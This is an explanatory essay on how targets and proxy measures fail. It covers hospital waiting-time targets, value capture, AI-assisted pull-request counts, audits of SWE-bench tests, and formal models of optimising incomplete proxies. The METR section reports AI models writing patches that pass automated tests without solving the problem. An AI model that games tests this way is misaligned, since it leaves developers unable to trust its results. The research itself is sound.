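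The researchers then compared patients' outcomes with what the smooth curve predicted, adjusting for patients who had moved. They estimated that deaths within 30 days fell by 14% among affected patients. The reduction after a year was only 3%, partly because more patients had died of other causes or later in their illness by then. *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2023), the published version, also reports the 21 minutes and the 14%.

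The target also distorted medical decisions. Doctors ordered more tests and admitted more people, and the extra patients received so little further treatment that they seem to have been admitted to meet the time limit. Government payments for inpatient care rose by roughly 5%. Falsified times probably don't explain the results, since an analysis of the final digits in the recorded times suggested that staff had miscoded fewer than 1% of them.

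Shorter waits, rather than extra admissions, appear to explain why a deadline that distorted decisions saved lives. Mortality fell most in the groups of patients whose waiting times fell most, and it did not fall more in groups whose admissions rose more. The researchers caution in their VoxEU column, however, that this comparison between groups is not causal. A study of more than five million patients in England, described in HealthExec's *Patients waiting 5-plus hours in the ED before hospital admission*, also linked delay to death, finding one extra death for every 82 people admitted six to eight hours after arriving.

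Waiting time was therefore a better proxy than it first appears. For someone with a serious infection or a heart attack, prompt treatment is a large part of good care. The doctors also didn't rush everyone. When many patients had been there almost four hours, newcomers with complicated problems waited longer, but the researchers found no such delay for those likely to leave within three hours.

The estimate of lives saved depends on the assumption that the patients whom staff hurried through were no healthier than others who would have stayed past four hours. The researchers found little difference in age and other characteristics, but doctors may have noticed differences that the records omit. The study holds staff and equipment constant to isolate the effect of the deadline, so it does not estimate the effect of the whole reform. It also does not count harm to people outside the department,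 such as those whose operations were cancelled. The fall in deaths that Gruber and colleagues estimate is compatible with the gaming that Bevan and Hood describe.

### When workers adopt the measure as their own aim

A teacher who alters an answer sheet knows that the child has not learned anything, but people can also lose sight of the difference between a measure and what it stands for. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen uses the term *value capture* for cases where someone with rich and subtle values enters a setting that offers a simplified, usually numerical version of them, and begins to follow the simplified version instead. Someone buys a step counter to become healthier and ends up caring about the step count. A scholar who loved her subject begins to choose projects by how many citations they will bring.

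MacIntyre's young chess player starts out wanting sweets and comes to value chess. In value capture the reverse happens, and someone who values the work comes to value the number instead. Nguyen thinks numbers are attractive partly because they are clear. A baker may be unsure whether she is becoming a better baker, but she can see whether she beat yesterday's count. However, an institution chose that number for its own purposes, such as comparing many people easily, and did not fit it to her reasons for baking.

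Value capture and the multitask model lead to different predictions about what happens when the bonus ends. In the model, the baker's preferences never change, so once the owner stops paying for speed, she goes back to splitting her effort as the owner asks, and the gain returns to 25. If value capture has led her to value speed for itself, she may keep neglecting care even without the bonus. Dropping the bonus in some randomly chosen bakeries would therefore be a useful test, although habit could also make bakers slow to change.

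The research on schools and hospitals was not designed to test whether targets change what people care about. Bevan and Hood quote the economist Julian Le Grand's argument that targets can turn public-spirited "knights" into self-interested "knaves", and they think that targets probably made gaming more common. But they had no count of how many people behaved in each way before and after the targets were introduced. Gaming also isn't the same as value capture, because someone can manipulate a number without caring about it. Gruber and colleagues quote a medical student's complaint that "patients are referred to by their time". That could mean that staff had come to care more about the time than the patient, or only that their managers were monitoring the time.

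Experiments on motivation provide stronger evidence for part of the idea. In a 2000 study by Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini, Israeli day-care centres started fining parents who collected their children late. More parents came late, and they continued to do so after the centres dropped the fine. Edward Deci, Richard Koestner and Richard Ryan reviewed 128 experiments in 1999 and concluded that people who expect a reward for an interesting task tend to choose it less often afterwards, though other psychologists dispute how general the effect is. These studies suggest that an incentive can weaken an existing motive, and that the change can outlast the incentive. They do not show people adopting a number as a new aim, which is the distinctive part of Nguyen's claim. The evidence for that part is still mostly examples, few of which include a record of what the person valued before being measured.

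The harm from value capture would also depend on the measure. An emergency doctor who came to care about short waits for their own sake would often still help her patients, but an eye specialist who cared only about new appointments would not.

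## What do output counts and automated tests miss in software work?

Programmers record their work in a shared, dated history, so a software company can count much of what they do. A programmer saves each small set of changes to the code as a *commit*, which she can later undo. When a piece of work is ready, she opens a *pull request*, a proposal to add it to the main version of the program. Automated *tests* run the code and check particular behaviours, such as whether a discount code takes 10% off the price. A colleague may also review the change. In an open-source project, where outsiders can propose changes too, a *maintainer* decides whether to accept, or *merge*, each one. Now and then the team packages the program as a numbered *release*.

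A count of pull requests gives a corrected spelling mistake the same weight as a new payment system. A test checks only what its author thought of. A maintainer also cares whether the next programmer can understand the code, and judges this partly by tacit knowledge of the project.

### Twice as many pull requests

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their productivity within twelve months by using AI. His email said productivity would be measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines 196,212 pull requests from 802 developers at the company. In early 2025 an active developer opened an average of 21.2 pull requests a month. By April 2026 the average was 44.3, or 2.09 times as many.

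There is little sign that developers gamed the target. The easiest way to do so would be to split each change into two pull requests, but the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and the share with ten lines or fewer fell from 31% to 22%, although the longer pull requests may partly reflect wordier code. The count also hardly moved when the target was announced. It rose as each developer started using AI and kept rising with further use. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain.

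It is less certain how much of the increase AI caused, because developers chose when to start using it. The researchers prefer an estimate of 1.46 times the earlier output, from a model that compares developers with their colleagues in the same month. Two stricter methods gave smaller effects, one of them statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Nobody got credit towards the target for reviewing other people's code, much as Amazon pickers get no credit on their scanners for helping to lift a heavy box. The company's total pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier number while its reviewers rose to only 1.5 times theirs, and AI tools took over much of the checking.

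| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Merged | 91% | 85% |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed with a comment written by a person | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |

The median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment. The target may have encouraged this, or reviewers may have had too much to read. Either way, the team may lose more than error-checking, because programmers also learn how a system works by reviewing one another's changes.

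Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. People reviewed AI-assisted pull requests less often than other pull requests, with a median gap of about eight percentage points. The gap disappeared when the figures were weighted by contributor, which suggests a few prolific people account for it. Comments per thousand lines of code fell for every kind of pull request.

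The share of pull requests at the company that nobody merged rose from 9% to 15%, although the researchers call the merge rate "essentially flat". The merge rate is a poor guide to whether the code got worse, because people were checking less before they merged. *Reverts*, which undo an earlier change, are more informative, and their share of all pull requests fell slightly.

Bug fixes per developer rose to 2.6 times their earlier level, growing faster than new features did. The researchers didn't have the company's log of reported faults, so they couldn't tell whether these fixes repaired old code or new AI-written code. In the week after merging an AI-written change, developers opened more bug fixes than after other changes, but they also opened more new features, by almost the same margin. They were busier in general, with no sign that they were mostly cleaning up.

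These results suggest that quality did not suddenly collapse, but the researchers accept that they "cannot rule out quality costs". Their data do not cover service failures, faults that customers found, or code that will be hard to change later. The harm from such code could stay hidden for years, as the damage in Scott's German forests did during the first generation of spruce.

### From commits to releases

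A company could count something closer to what its customers receive. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared most groups of AI adopters with similar developers from a year earlier, because many people who seem not to use AI today use it privately. The table shows the estimated percentage increase in each measure over the developer's earlier level, about five to seven months after adoption.

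| Measure | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% | 658% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | not estimated |

Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types. An interactive agent writes and edits code alongside her, and an autonomous agent takes a task and works on it alone. Adding up the rows gives the paper's headline figures, a rise of about 180% in commits and 30% in releases. The sums combine estimates for different groups of people, some from 2022 and some from 2025. The commit total also includes autonomous agents, while the release total does not, because those agents cannot release software themselves. Without them, the rise in commits is about 145%, still much larger than the rise of about 30% in releases.

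Demirer and colleagues explain the gap by bottlenecks. Someone still has to review, combine and release the code, and extra code is a poor substitute for that work. In their model, if AI multiplies the output of one stage by *A* and human effort at the next stage stays the same, the next stage's output is multiplied by

(0.75/*A*<sup>3</sup> + 0.25)<sup>−1/3</sup>

Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by about 3.3. The formula predicts that this would raise the number of files changed by 54%, and the study found 51%. Even an unlimited supply of code would raise that number by only 59%, according to the formula. Applying the formula four more times, through commits, pull requests and projects, gives a 9% rise in releases, compared with the 10% observed. The researchers chose the model's two parameters to match these autocomplete figures, so the close fit is not independent evidence for the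 model.

The same pattern could also appear if much of the extra code was not worth releasing. In *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, Eastwood reports that Demirer suggests moving resources towards merging, releasing and maintaining software. That should help if these stages are the constraint, but it won't do much if nobody needs the code.

The researchers then looked at whether people used the new software. New apps on Apple's App Store rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026, but each month's new apps still collected roughly the same total number of ratings in their first three months. The share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86%. Downloads of new Android apps were also flat, and downloads of new Chrome extensions continued to decline.

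Demirer and colleagues conclude that most of the extra apps are not reaching users. But if the number of new apps doubled while the share with at least ten ratings fell from 21% to 14%, the number that found a small audience would still rise by a third. Some people may have gained an app that suits them better, even though total use did not grow.

Downloads are also a weak proxy for quality. The new apps may be worse, or good ones may be harder to find among so many, and the researchers say they cannot tell which from their data. Their data also exclude software that companies build for their own use. Neither this study nor the study of the doubling target examined the quality of the code. Expert reviewers could judge a sample of changes without knowing who wrote them, and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has done something close to that.

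### Patches that pass the tests but not the review

AI developers often report how many programming problems their models can solve, usually as judged by automated tests. A widely used set, SWE-bench Verified, contains 500 problems from open-source projects. For each one, the model reads a description and writes a *patch* (a change to the code). The patch counts as correct if it passes tests that the model has not seen, taken from the project's own fix.

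METR's *Research Update* (2025) compares tests with human judgement on 18 tasks from two other open-source projects. An agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests in 38% of its attempts. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of the agent's patches and found none that a maintainer could merge as it stood.

Only four of those 15 patches had passed the tests, so the percentages mean little. All 11 that failed the tests did not do the main job correctly, and neither did one of the four that passed. The tests were a fairly good guide to whether a patch did its main job, but hardly any guide to the rest of the work. Three of the four passing patches had inadequate documentation, and all four lacked adequate tests of their own. The reviewers estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to finish a passing patch, about a third of the time the whole task had taken the original programmer.

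Cheating on the tests does not explain this gap, because the agent could not see them and METR excluded the attempts in which it had found the human solution online.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports a larger comparison. Four active maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 patches that five AI models had written for 95 problems, mixed with 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged. METR did not tell the maintainers which patches came from AI, though they may have guessed or recognised some.

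The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, even though all of them had previously been merged. Maintainers disagree with one another, and a project's standards can change. METR allowed for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would score 50%. After this adjustment, the models' scores from maintainers were still an average of 24 percentage points lower than their test scores. METR concluded that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI patches that pass the tests.

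The adjustment assumes that maintainers reject good AI patches as often as good human ones. The 68% is also imprecise because it comes from only 47 patches. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 54% to 80%, and METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty. When METR counted a patch as a success if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being acceptable, the models' scores were again about half their test scores, so objections to final details don't explain the whole gap.

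Maintainers rejected patches that had passed the tests mainly because they were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, broke something elsewhere in the program, or did not properly solve the problem. Tests can reasonably leave style to a human reviewer, but they are supposed to catch patches that don't solve the problem. The reasons for rejection changed as models improved. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet, more patches passed review, but more also passed the tests without solving the problem. The improvement from Claude 4 Opus to Claude 4.5 Sonnet was mostly in how well the code was written.

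METR does not present this as a fixed limit on what AI can do. The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor usually revises a patch after a maintainer comments on it. Better instructions might fix many of the style problems. The newest model in the comparison dates from 2025, and later ones may do better. However, the review was lenient in one respect, because maintainers normally require tests and METR told them to overlook missing ones.

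### Tests that reject correct code

A test can also reject good work. Suppose a user reports that a program crashes when a file is missing, and the project's own fix makes the program display "File not found". If the test checks for those exact words, a patch that displays "Missing file" fails, although it solves the problem just as well and the user never asked for particular wording. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains that programmers write such tests to check one particular change, not to judge every possible solution.

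In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified. At least 59.4% of the audited problems, or about 82, had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions, according to The Decoder's article *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. OpenAI had picked problems that models often failed, so this rate does not describe the whole set. The 82 problems are about 16% of the 500.

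METR had assumed that the tests never reject a good patch. When its maintainers looked at 31 failed patches, they found a valid patch for only one of 27 problems. The sample was small and not random, but the two results are compatible, because a test that would reject some correct solutions will also reject many wrong ones. Most of the patches that fail it may therefore still be bad.

OpenAI first recommended a harder set, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement, then audited its 731 public problems too. An automated filter flagged 286 as suspect. Researchers working with AI agents judged 200 of these to be broken, while a separate team of experienced engineers, with five reviewing each problem, judged 249 to be broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the public problems were broken and withdrew its recommendation. Nobody reviewed the problems the filter had passed, so the true share could be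 higher.

Some tests required details that the description did not mention, while others checked so little that an incomplete patch could pass. The engineers chose thin testing as the main fault for 9.4% of the problems in the set, compared with 4.1% in the review by researchers and agents. OpenAI has an interest in the outcome because overly strict tests lower its models' scores, but it also counted thin tests as a fault, even though they raise those scores.

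Tests that require irrelevant details partly reward something of no value, so they are not subset proxies. An exam has the same flaw if a teacher can raise its scores by altering answer sheets.

Errors in opposite directions may partly cancel in a total score, but this does not make the score reliable. The best models' pass rate on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If about 30% of the problems are broken, a model scoring 80.3% must have passed broken problems that make up at least a tenth of the whole set. It may have written incomplete patches that passed tests that checked too little, or correctly guessed an unstated requirement. The score alone does not distinguish those passes from real solutions.

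## Why does optimising an incomplete measure eventually do harm?

Code can pass every automated test and still be hard to read. A team that starts focusing on test results won't necessarily write less readable code, because it may be able to use time it previously wasted. The outcome depends on how hard the team tries to improve its test results and what it must give up to improve them further. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) models this trade-off mathematically. The paper describes a person who gives a goal to a robot, but the same mathematics applies to other settings, such as a bakery.

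The computer scientist Stuart Russell described the basic worry informally before the model existed, in a passage that one of the paper's reviewers quotes in a report published by NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. He warned that a system whose objective covers only some of the variables "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell worked out conditions under which this always happens, and further conditions under which it leaves people worse off.

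### Attributes, limits and an optimiser

The model represents the world as a list of numerical attributes, and more of each is better. For a bakery, the attributes might be output, low waste, bread quality and teaching. The owner cares about all four but measures only the first two.

The bakery has limited resources, so it can't have as much of everything as the owner would like. A *cost function* assigns a number to every combination of attributes, and the bakery can achieve a combination only if its cost stays within the limit. Raising any attribute raises the cost, and lowering any attribute frees resources. Each attribute also has a lower bound, the worst level it can reach.

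The owner's two measures form a subset proxy. An *optimiser*, which could be a robot, a manager or a scheduling program, changes the bakery gradually until the proxy is as high as the resources allow. The only condition Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell place on these changes is that every step must stay within the bakery's resources.

In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the baker neglected care because effort tired her and only speed earned a bonus. The optimiser here does not tire and has no preferences of its own. The conflict comes entirely from limited resources, so it would remain even if every baker were willing to do whatever the owner asked.

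### Why unmeasured attributes fall to their minimum

The first theorem is that if the optimiser settles at some state, every unmeasured attribute is at its lower bound there.

To see why, suppose the bakery settled at a state in which the apprentices still received some teaching. The optimiser could cut the teaching slightly, which would free some working hours without changing the proxy, because the proxy doesn't include teaching. The hours needed for production change without sudden jumps as output rises, so the freed hours would allow at least a small increase in output, and that would raise the proxy. The optimiser would therefore not have settled there, because a higher proxy was still possible. The same argument applies to any other unmeasured attribute above its minimum.

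This proof doesn't use the true goal, so it can't show on its own that anyone ends up worse off. For the same reason, as Neth points out, the theorem also covers proxies that correlate with the true goal. Suppose the owner cares only about customers' loyalty but rewards staff for stamps on loyalty cards. If winning loyalty and handing out stamps each take separate effort, loyalty is an unmeasured attribute, and maximising the stamps drives it to its minimum, even if the two had moved together for years before anyone rewarded the stamps.

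### The bakery in numbers

Suppose each of the four attributes is at least 0, their squares add up to at most 100, and the bakery's value to its owner is the sum of the attributes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use the same formulas for a website that recommends content. Its designers include advertising revenue and engagement quality in the proxy but leave out content diversity and community well-being.

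Because the attributes are squared, each extra unit of an attribute uses more resources than the last. Raising output from 3 to 4 uses 7 units of resources, while raising it from 6 to 7 uses 13. The table shows a bakery that starts with good bread and good teaching but rather low output and a lot of waste. The proxy is the sum of output and low waste.

| Output | Low waste | Bread quality | Teaching | Proxy | Value |
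|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| 3.74 | 3.74 | 6 | 6 | 7.5 | 19.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6.68 | 6.68 | 2.32 | 2.32 | 13.4 | 18 |
| 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At the start, the bakery uses only 90 of its 100 units of resources. The owner can use the other 10 to raise output and cut waste without taking anything from quality or teaching. After that, the owner can improve the proxy only by taking resources from quality or teaching.

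Trading quality for output benefits the owner at first, because output is low and takes few resources to increase, while quality is high and a small cut frees many resources. In the second row, a small cut in quality allows an increase in output about 1.6 times as large. When all four attributes are at 5, the owner gains exactly as much output as she loses in quality. At (7, 7, 1, 1), a small cut in quality allows an increase in output only a seventh as large, but the optimiser still makes the cut because it raises the proxy.

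The value stays at or above its starting level until the proxy has completed about 90% of its rise. The last step in the table adds only 0.14 to the proxy and takes 1.86 from the value. Someone who looks only at output and waste would see steady improvement, and could not tell that the first half of the rise had helped the bakery and the second half had hurt it.

Imbue's *Dylan Hadfield-Menell, UC Berkeley/MIT* (2021), the page for a podcast interview, describes optimising a proxy in the model as first doing good and later doing harm. The early gain is not guaranteed. If the bakery starts at (6, 6, 3.74, 3.74), it has no spare resources and already has plenty of output, so raising the proxy reduces its value from the first step. A careless optimiser could also do harm immediately from the original starting point, (3, 3, 6, 6). Moving to (3.1, 3.1, 0, 0) raises the proxy slightly but cuts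 the value from 18 to 6.2, and the first theorem does not rule out this move.

Measuring nobler things does not solve the problem. If the owner scored only quality and teaching, the bakery would end at (0, 0, 7.07, 7.07). The bread would be superb and the apprentices excellent, but there would be almost nothing to sell. The value would again be 14.1.

Measuring more attributes helps. The final value is 10 with one attribute in the proxy, 14.1 with two, 17.3 with three and 20 with all four. But an owner who starts at 18 would still lose by maximising a proxy that covers three of the four things she cares about.

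### How bad can it get?

In the table, the damage stops when quality and teaching reach 0. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem covers the case where unmeasured attributes can fall much further.

It relies on a condition called *compactness*. For every level of value, the set of all combinations of attributes that the available resources allow and that are worth at least that much, ignoring the lower bounds, must include its own edges and not stretch to infinity in any direction. In practice, nobody can keep changing the bakery in the same direction forever without running out of resources or making the bakery worth less than the chosen level.

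The theorem is that optimising any subset proxy can do unlimited harm if and only if this condition holds. More exactly, for any such proxy and any level of value, however low, the optimiser eventually brings the value down to that level or lower, provided that an unmeasured attribute can fall far enough.

The main step of the proof resembles the earlier one. If the set of feasible states worth at least some amount, say 5, is compact, one state in it has the highest proxy. From that state, as long as the lower bound allows it, the optimiser can give up a little more of an unmeasured attribute to increase a measured one, which raises the proxy above that of any state in the set. The feasible states with the highest proxy therefore lie outside the set, so they are worth less than 5.

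The sum of squares can't illustrate unlimited harm, because a negative quality score has a positive square and so would use up resources instead of freeing them. Neth's smaller example works better. It has two attributes, output *x* and training *y*, with the limit 2<sup>*x*</sup> + 2<sup>*y*</sup> ≤ 20 and the value *x* + *y*. Earlier, training could not fall below 0, but here we let it, because apprentices can pick up bad habits that somebody later has to correct. The table shows what happens when an owner maximises output.

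| Lowest possible training | Final output | Final value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| −1 | 4.29 | 3.29 |
| −2 | 4.30 | 2.30 |
| −10 | 4.32 | −5.68 |

Lowering training further barely raises output, but the optimiser keeps lowering it as long as output rises at all. An owner who started with output and training both at 2, for a value of 4, ends up slightly better off if training can't fall below 0, but worse off if it can fall to −1.

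Diminishing returns make compactness more likely. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that compactness holds if each attribute contributes separately to both value and resource use, if the benefit an attribute adds per unit of resources shrinks towards zero as the attribute grows, and if every extra unit of an attribute uses at least some fixed minimum of resources. Compactness fails if trading one attribute for another remains worthwhile forever, as when the owner divides a fixed total between two attributes and the measured one always matters twice as much as the other.

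A NeurIPS reviewer, in a published report, thought the second theorem close to circular. In the reviewer's paraphrase, moving arbitrarily far must do arbitrarily great harm unless it is possible to move that far without doing such harm. The paraphrase describes the logic fairly, but the theorem is still useful because it identifies what an owner needs to know: whether losses in unmeasured attributes eventually outweigh further gains in measured ones, and how far the unmeasured ones can fall.

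### Neth's two objections

Neth accepts the theorem but doubts that compactness explains proxy failure. His first objection is that the harm is guaranteed only if the lower bounds are low enough. Many attributes can't fall indefinitely. For example, a bakery that sells bad enough bread breaks food-safety law, and inspectors may close it before the bread gets worse. If the owner starts at (2, 2) and can't reduce training below 0, compactness holds, but maximising output leaves her better off.

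The second objection is that compactness excludes any true goal with a worst possible value. Suppose the owner can lose at most the money she has put into the bakery. The set of feasible states worth at least that worst value then includes every feasible state. That set is unbounded, because the cost function always allows less of everything, so the condition fails even though a proxy can still harm her.

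Neth shows this by rewriting *x* + *y* on a scale from 0 to 1 with the formula

1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−(*x* + *y*)</sup>)

The new scale ranks every state as before. The best balance is still at *x* = *y* ≈ 3.32, and an owner who maximises output still ends up with no training. But compactness held on the old scale and fails on the new one. Compactness therefore can't be what makes the proxy harmful, because it depends on how the owner's preferences are written down, even when the preferences stay the same.

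### Minimal Balance and Actual Balance

Neth proposes two replacements. *Minimal Balance* holds if, in every achievable state with the highest possible value, at least one unmeasured attribute is above its minimum. Maximising the proxy drives all the unmeasured attributes to their minimum, so under Minimal Balance it can't lead to the best outcome.

The four-attribute bakery satisfies this condition because its best state is (5, 5, 5, 5), where quality and teaching are both well above 0. But missing the best outcome is a mild failure, since the owner may still be better off than before.

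The *Actual Balance* condition holds if some unmeasured attribute starts above its minimum, and every achievable state with that attribute at its minimum is worth less to the owner than the starting state. Maximising the proxy then necessarily leaves the owner worse off than at the start.

This condition holds for teaching and for the bakery that starts at (3, 3, 6, 6), with a value of 18. If the bakery's quality is 0, the best the owner can do is divide the resources equally among the other three attributes, at about 5.77 each, which gives a value of 17.3, less than the original 18.

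It fails for a bakery that starts at (2, 2, 2, 2), with a value of 8. Maximising the proxy raises the value to 14.1, because the bakery was using only 16 of its 100 units of resources. Even so, the last part of the improvement in the proxy does harm. The owner could raise output and low waste to 6.78 each without changing quality or teaching, for a value of 17.6. Raising the proxy another 4%, to its maximum, reduces that value by nearly a fifth.

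Actual Balance guarantees harm, but harm can also occur without it, so an owner should not conclude that a target is safe just because the condition fails. For example, a bakery that starts at (4, 4, 4, 4) has a value of 16. The condition fails because a state with no quality could be worth as much as 17.3. Maximising the proxy still lowers the bakery's value to 14.1, since the optimiser minimises quality and teaching together. In this example, every starting value above 14.1 leads to a loss.

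It is harder to say whether real organisations satisfy these conditions. Neth compares Minimal Balance to a negotiation in which a representative for each attribute bargains over limited resources. A reasonable settlement would give each of them something. The analogy is suggestive, but an attribute has no claim to a fair share. For example, people who bought washing machines were right to let their skill at scrubbing clothes on river stones disappear.

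He defends Actual Balance by arguing that things are usually at least somewhat balanced already, often for a reason. This seems more plausible for a well-run bakery than for a failing one, which suggests that a strict target is most dangerous where the work is already good and most useful where it is bad. English emergency departments may be an example of places where the work was bad, since nearly a quarter of patients were staying more than four hours before the target took hold. The Boston bakery that Sennett visited is harder to classify, because it stayed profitable even though hardly anyone there still knew how to bake.

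Neth also defines two measures of the damage. *Ideal proxy loss* is the best possible value minus the value after maximising the proxy. *Actual proxy loss* is the starting value minus the value after maximising the proxy. For the bakery that starts at 18, the ideal loss is 5.9 and the actual loss is 3.9. For the one that starts at 8, the actual loss is −6.1, which is a gain.

The owner can use these figures to work out how much to pay for complete measurement. If she would otherwise maximise the proxy, measuring quality and teaching as well is worthwhile as long as it costs less than 5.9. If she would otherwise leave the bakery at 18, the limit is 2, because the best possible value is 20. An owner who is already doing well may therefore be right not to optimise the proxy or pay for a better one.

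### Can a complete measure also do harm?

The harm discussed so far comes from attributes the proxy leaves out. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) study a proxy that includes every attribute people care about but weighs them differently than people do. They call it a *tradeoff proxy*.

Maximising such a proxy always leads to the *Pareto frontier*, the set of states in which nobody can raise one attribute without lowering another. But Cross and colleagues prove that, for any state on the frontier, however little people value it, some tradeoff proxy will lead there. In their example, an AI system runs a restaurant and has accurate data on both the number of meals and customers' satisfaction. Some proxies that reward both will still lead it to serve as many meals as possible and sacrifice satisfaction completely.

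In the four-attribute bakery, the worst states on the frontier have one attribute at 10 and the rest at 0, for a value of 10. A badly chosen complete measure can therefore lead to a worse result than a sensible measure of only two attributes, which leads to a value of 14.1.

The theorem shows that such proxies exist but, as Cross and colleagues acknowledge, not how likely they are. In the bakery, the weights have to be badly wrong before they do much damage. Suppose the proxy includes all four attributes but counts output and low waste more heavily than quality and teaching.

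| Extra weight on output and low waste | Final value |
|---|---|
| None | 20 |
| Twice as much | 19.0 |
| Three times as much | 17.9 |
| Five times as much | 16.6 |

An owner who starts at 18 still gains if she gives output and low waste double weight, and roughly breaks even if she gives them triple. In Baker's model of incentive pay, too, somewhat wrong weights did much less harm than leaving out half the job. A rough score for teaching may therefore be much better than none, as long as it reflects teaching.

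### What the model leaves out

The theorems describe where optimisation ends but not how long it takes to get there. A bakery might take a month to reach the point where further optimisation does harm, or it might take fifty years. People also seldom push a measure as far as it will go, because they get tired, lose interest or notice that something has gone wrong. Stopping early can prevent most of the harm. Neth thinks proxy failure is a particular concern for AI systems because developers often train them under heavy optimisation pressure.

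The basic model also leaves out uncertainty. It assumes that the owner's counts are exact, so a high score is never due to luck. When counts are inexact, luck is a separate reason why selecting for high scores can disappoint. The model also assumes that the optimiser knows what each change will do and controls everything that matters, but in a real bakery a new competitor or a flour shortage can alter all four attributes. Neth notes that this lack of control might sometimes keep unmeasured attributes from reaching their minimum, though nobody should rely on it.

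Nobody in the model cheats, either. Unlike the Chicago teachers who altered answer sheets, the optimiser can raise the proxy only by baking more bread or wasting less. A baker who instead falsifies the waste log can improve the figure without taking time away from her apprentices. She can keep teaching them, but the owner no longer knows how much bread the bakery wastes.

The most questionable assumption is that giving up some of an unmeasured attribute always frees resources for the measured ones. A NeurIPS reviewer complained that the assumptions about strict increases "are doing a lot of work" and that the paper did not explain them well enough. In many jobs, the attributes support one another. In a bakery, for example, bad bread goes unsold and staff throw it away, so poor quality increases waste.

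If the bakery has the same limit on resources but its score for low waste can never exceed its score for bread quality, an owner who maximises output and low waste ends at about (8.16, 4.08, 4.08, 0), with a value of 16.3 instead of 14.1. She still doesn't measure quality, but she has to maintain it to keep waste down. Teaching has no such protection and still falls to 0. It would have some if apprentices eventually became the bakers who produce the output, but only if the owner looked far enough ahead.

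Researchers who study manufacturing have long disagreed about how common such support is. The Institute for Manufacturing's *Trade-off Models*, a guide from the University of Cambridge, describes Ferdows and De Meyer's "sand cone" model, in which a factory can trade one capability against another in the short term, but lasting improvement has to begin with quality. *Impact pathways*, an article on how firms develop their operations, gives the full order as quality, dependability, speed and cost. Each layer needs continued investment in the layers below it, as a pile of sand needs a wider base to grow taller. On this view, a factory that cut quality to save money would eventually find it harder to reduce its costs.

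The same article reports that after many empirical tests, scholars have rejected the idea that either trade-offs or this cumulative pattern holds everywhere. An owner therefore has to find out which unmeasured attributes support the measured ones. The four-hour target in English emergency departments protected some of the care it did not measure, but the eye clinic's target for new appointments did not protect follow-up appointments.

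## When does selecting for high scores stop selecting for quality?

A measure can also mislead when resources are not scarce. Suppose a bakery chain gives thousands of applicants a baking test and hires those with the highest scores. The test doesn't make anyone a better or worse baker, so the result depends only on how often a high score comes from skill and how often it comes from error. Each applicant's score is

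*M* = *G* + error

where *G* is her true quality. Suppose quality follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. About one applicant in 44 is then better than 2.

### Ordinary luck

If the errors are also normal, have the same variance as quality and are unrelated to it, people who score *m* have an average quality of *m*/2. An applicant who scores 4 most likely has a quality of 2 and 2 points of luck. She is about 55 times less likely to be an average baker with 4 points of luck, because one very unusual event is much rarer than two moderately unusual ones together.

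Stricter selection still raises average quality, but half as much as it raises average scores. The top 10% of applicants have an average score of 2.48 and an average quality of 1.24. These averages are 3.77 and 1.88 for the top 1%, and 5.60 and 2.80 for the top 0.01%. Manheim and Garrabrant call this mild failure regressional.

### One applicant in a hundred has a trick

Now suppose the test measures quality exactly for 99% of applicants, but the other 1% have found a way to game it that adds 10 points. Good and bad bakers are equally likely to have found it. Applicants who score between 2 and 3 have an average quality of about 2.3, but those who score above 5 average about 0.

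Only about three in ten million applicants are good enough to score above 5 honestly, so nearly everyone above 5 has the trick. Because the trick is unrelated to quality, these people are a random sample of all applicants, with 10 points added to their scores. The table shows what happens as the chain raises its cutoff.

| Minimum score | Share of applicants who pass | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
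| None | 100% | 0 |
| 1 | 17% | 1.43 |
| 1.7 | 5.4% | 1.72 |
| 3 | 1.1% | 0.39 |
| 5 | 1.0% | 0.00 |
| 10 | 0.5% | 0.80 |
| 12 | 0.02% | 2.37 |

Quality is highest at a cutoff of about 1.7. Above that, it falls sharply and recovers only when everyone left has the trick, because the extra 10 points it gives then no longer affect who comes first.

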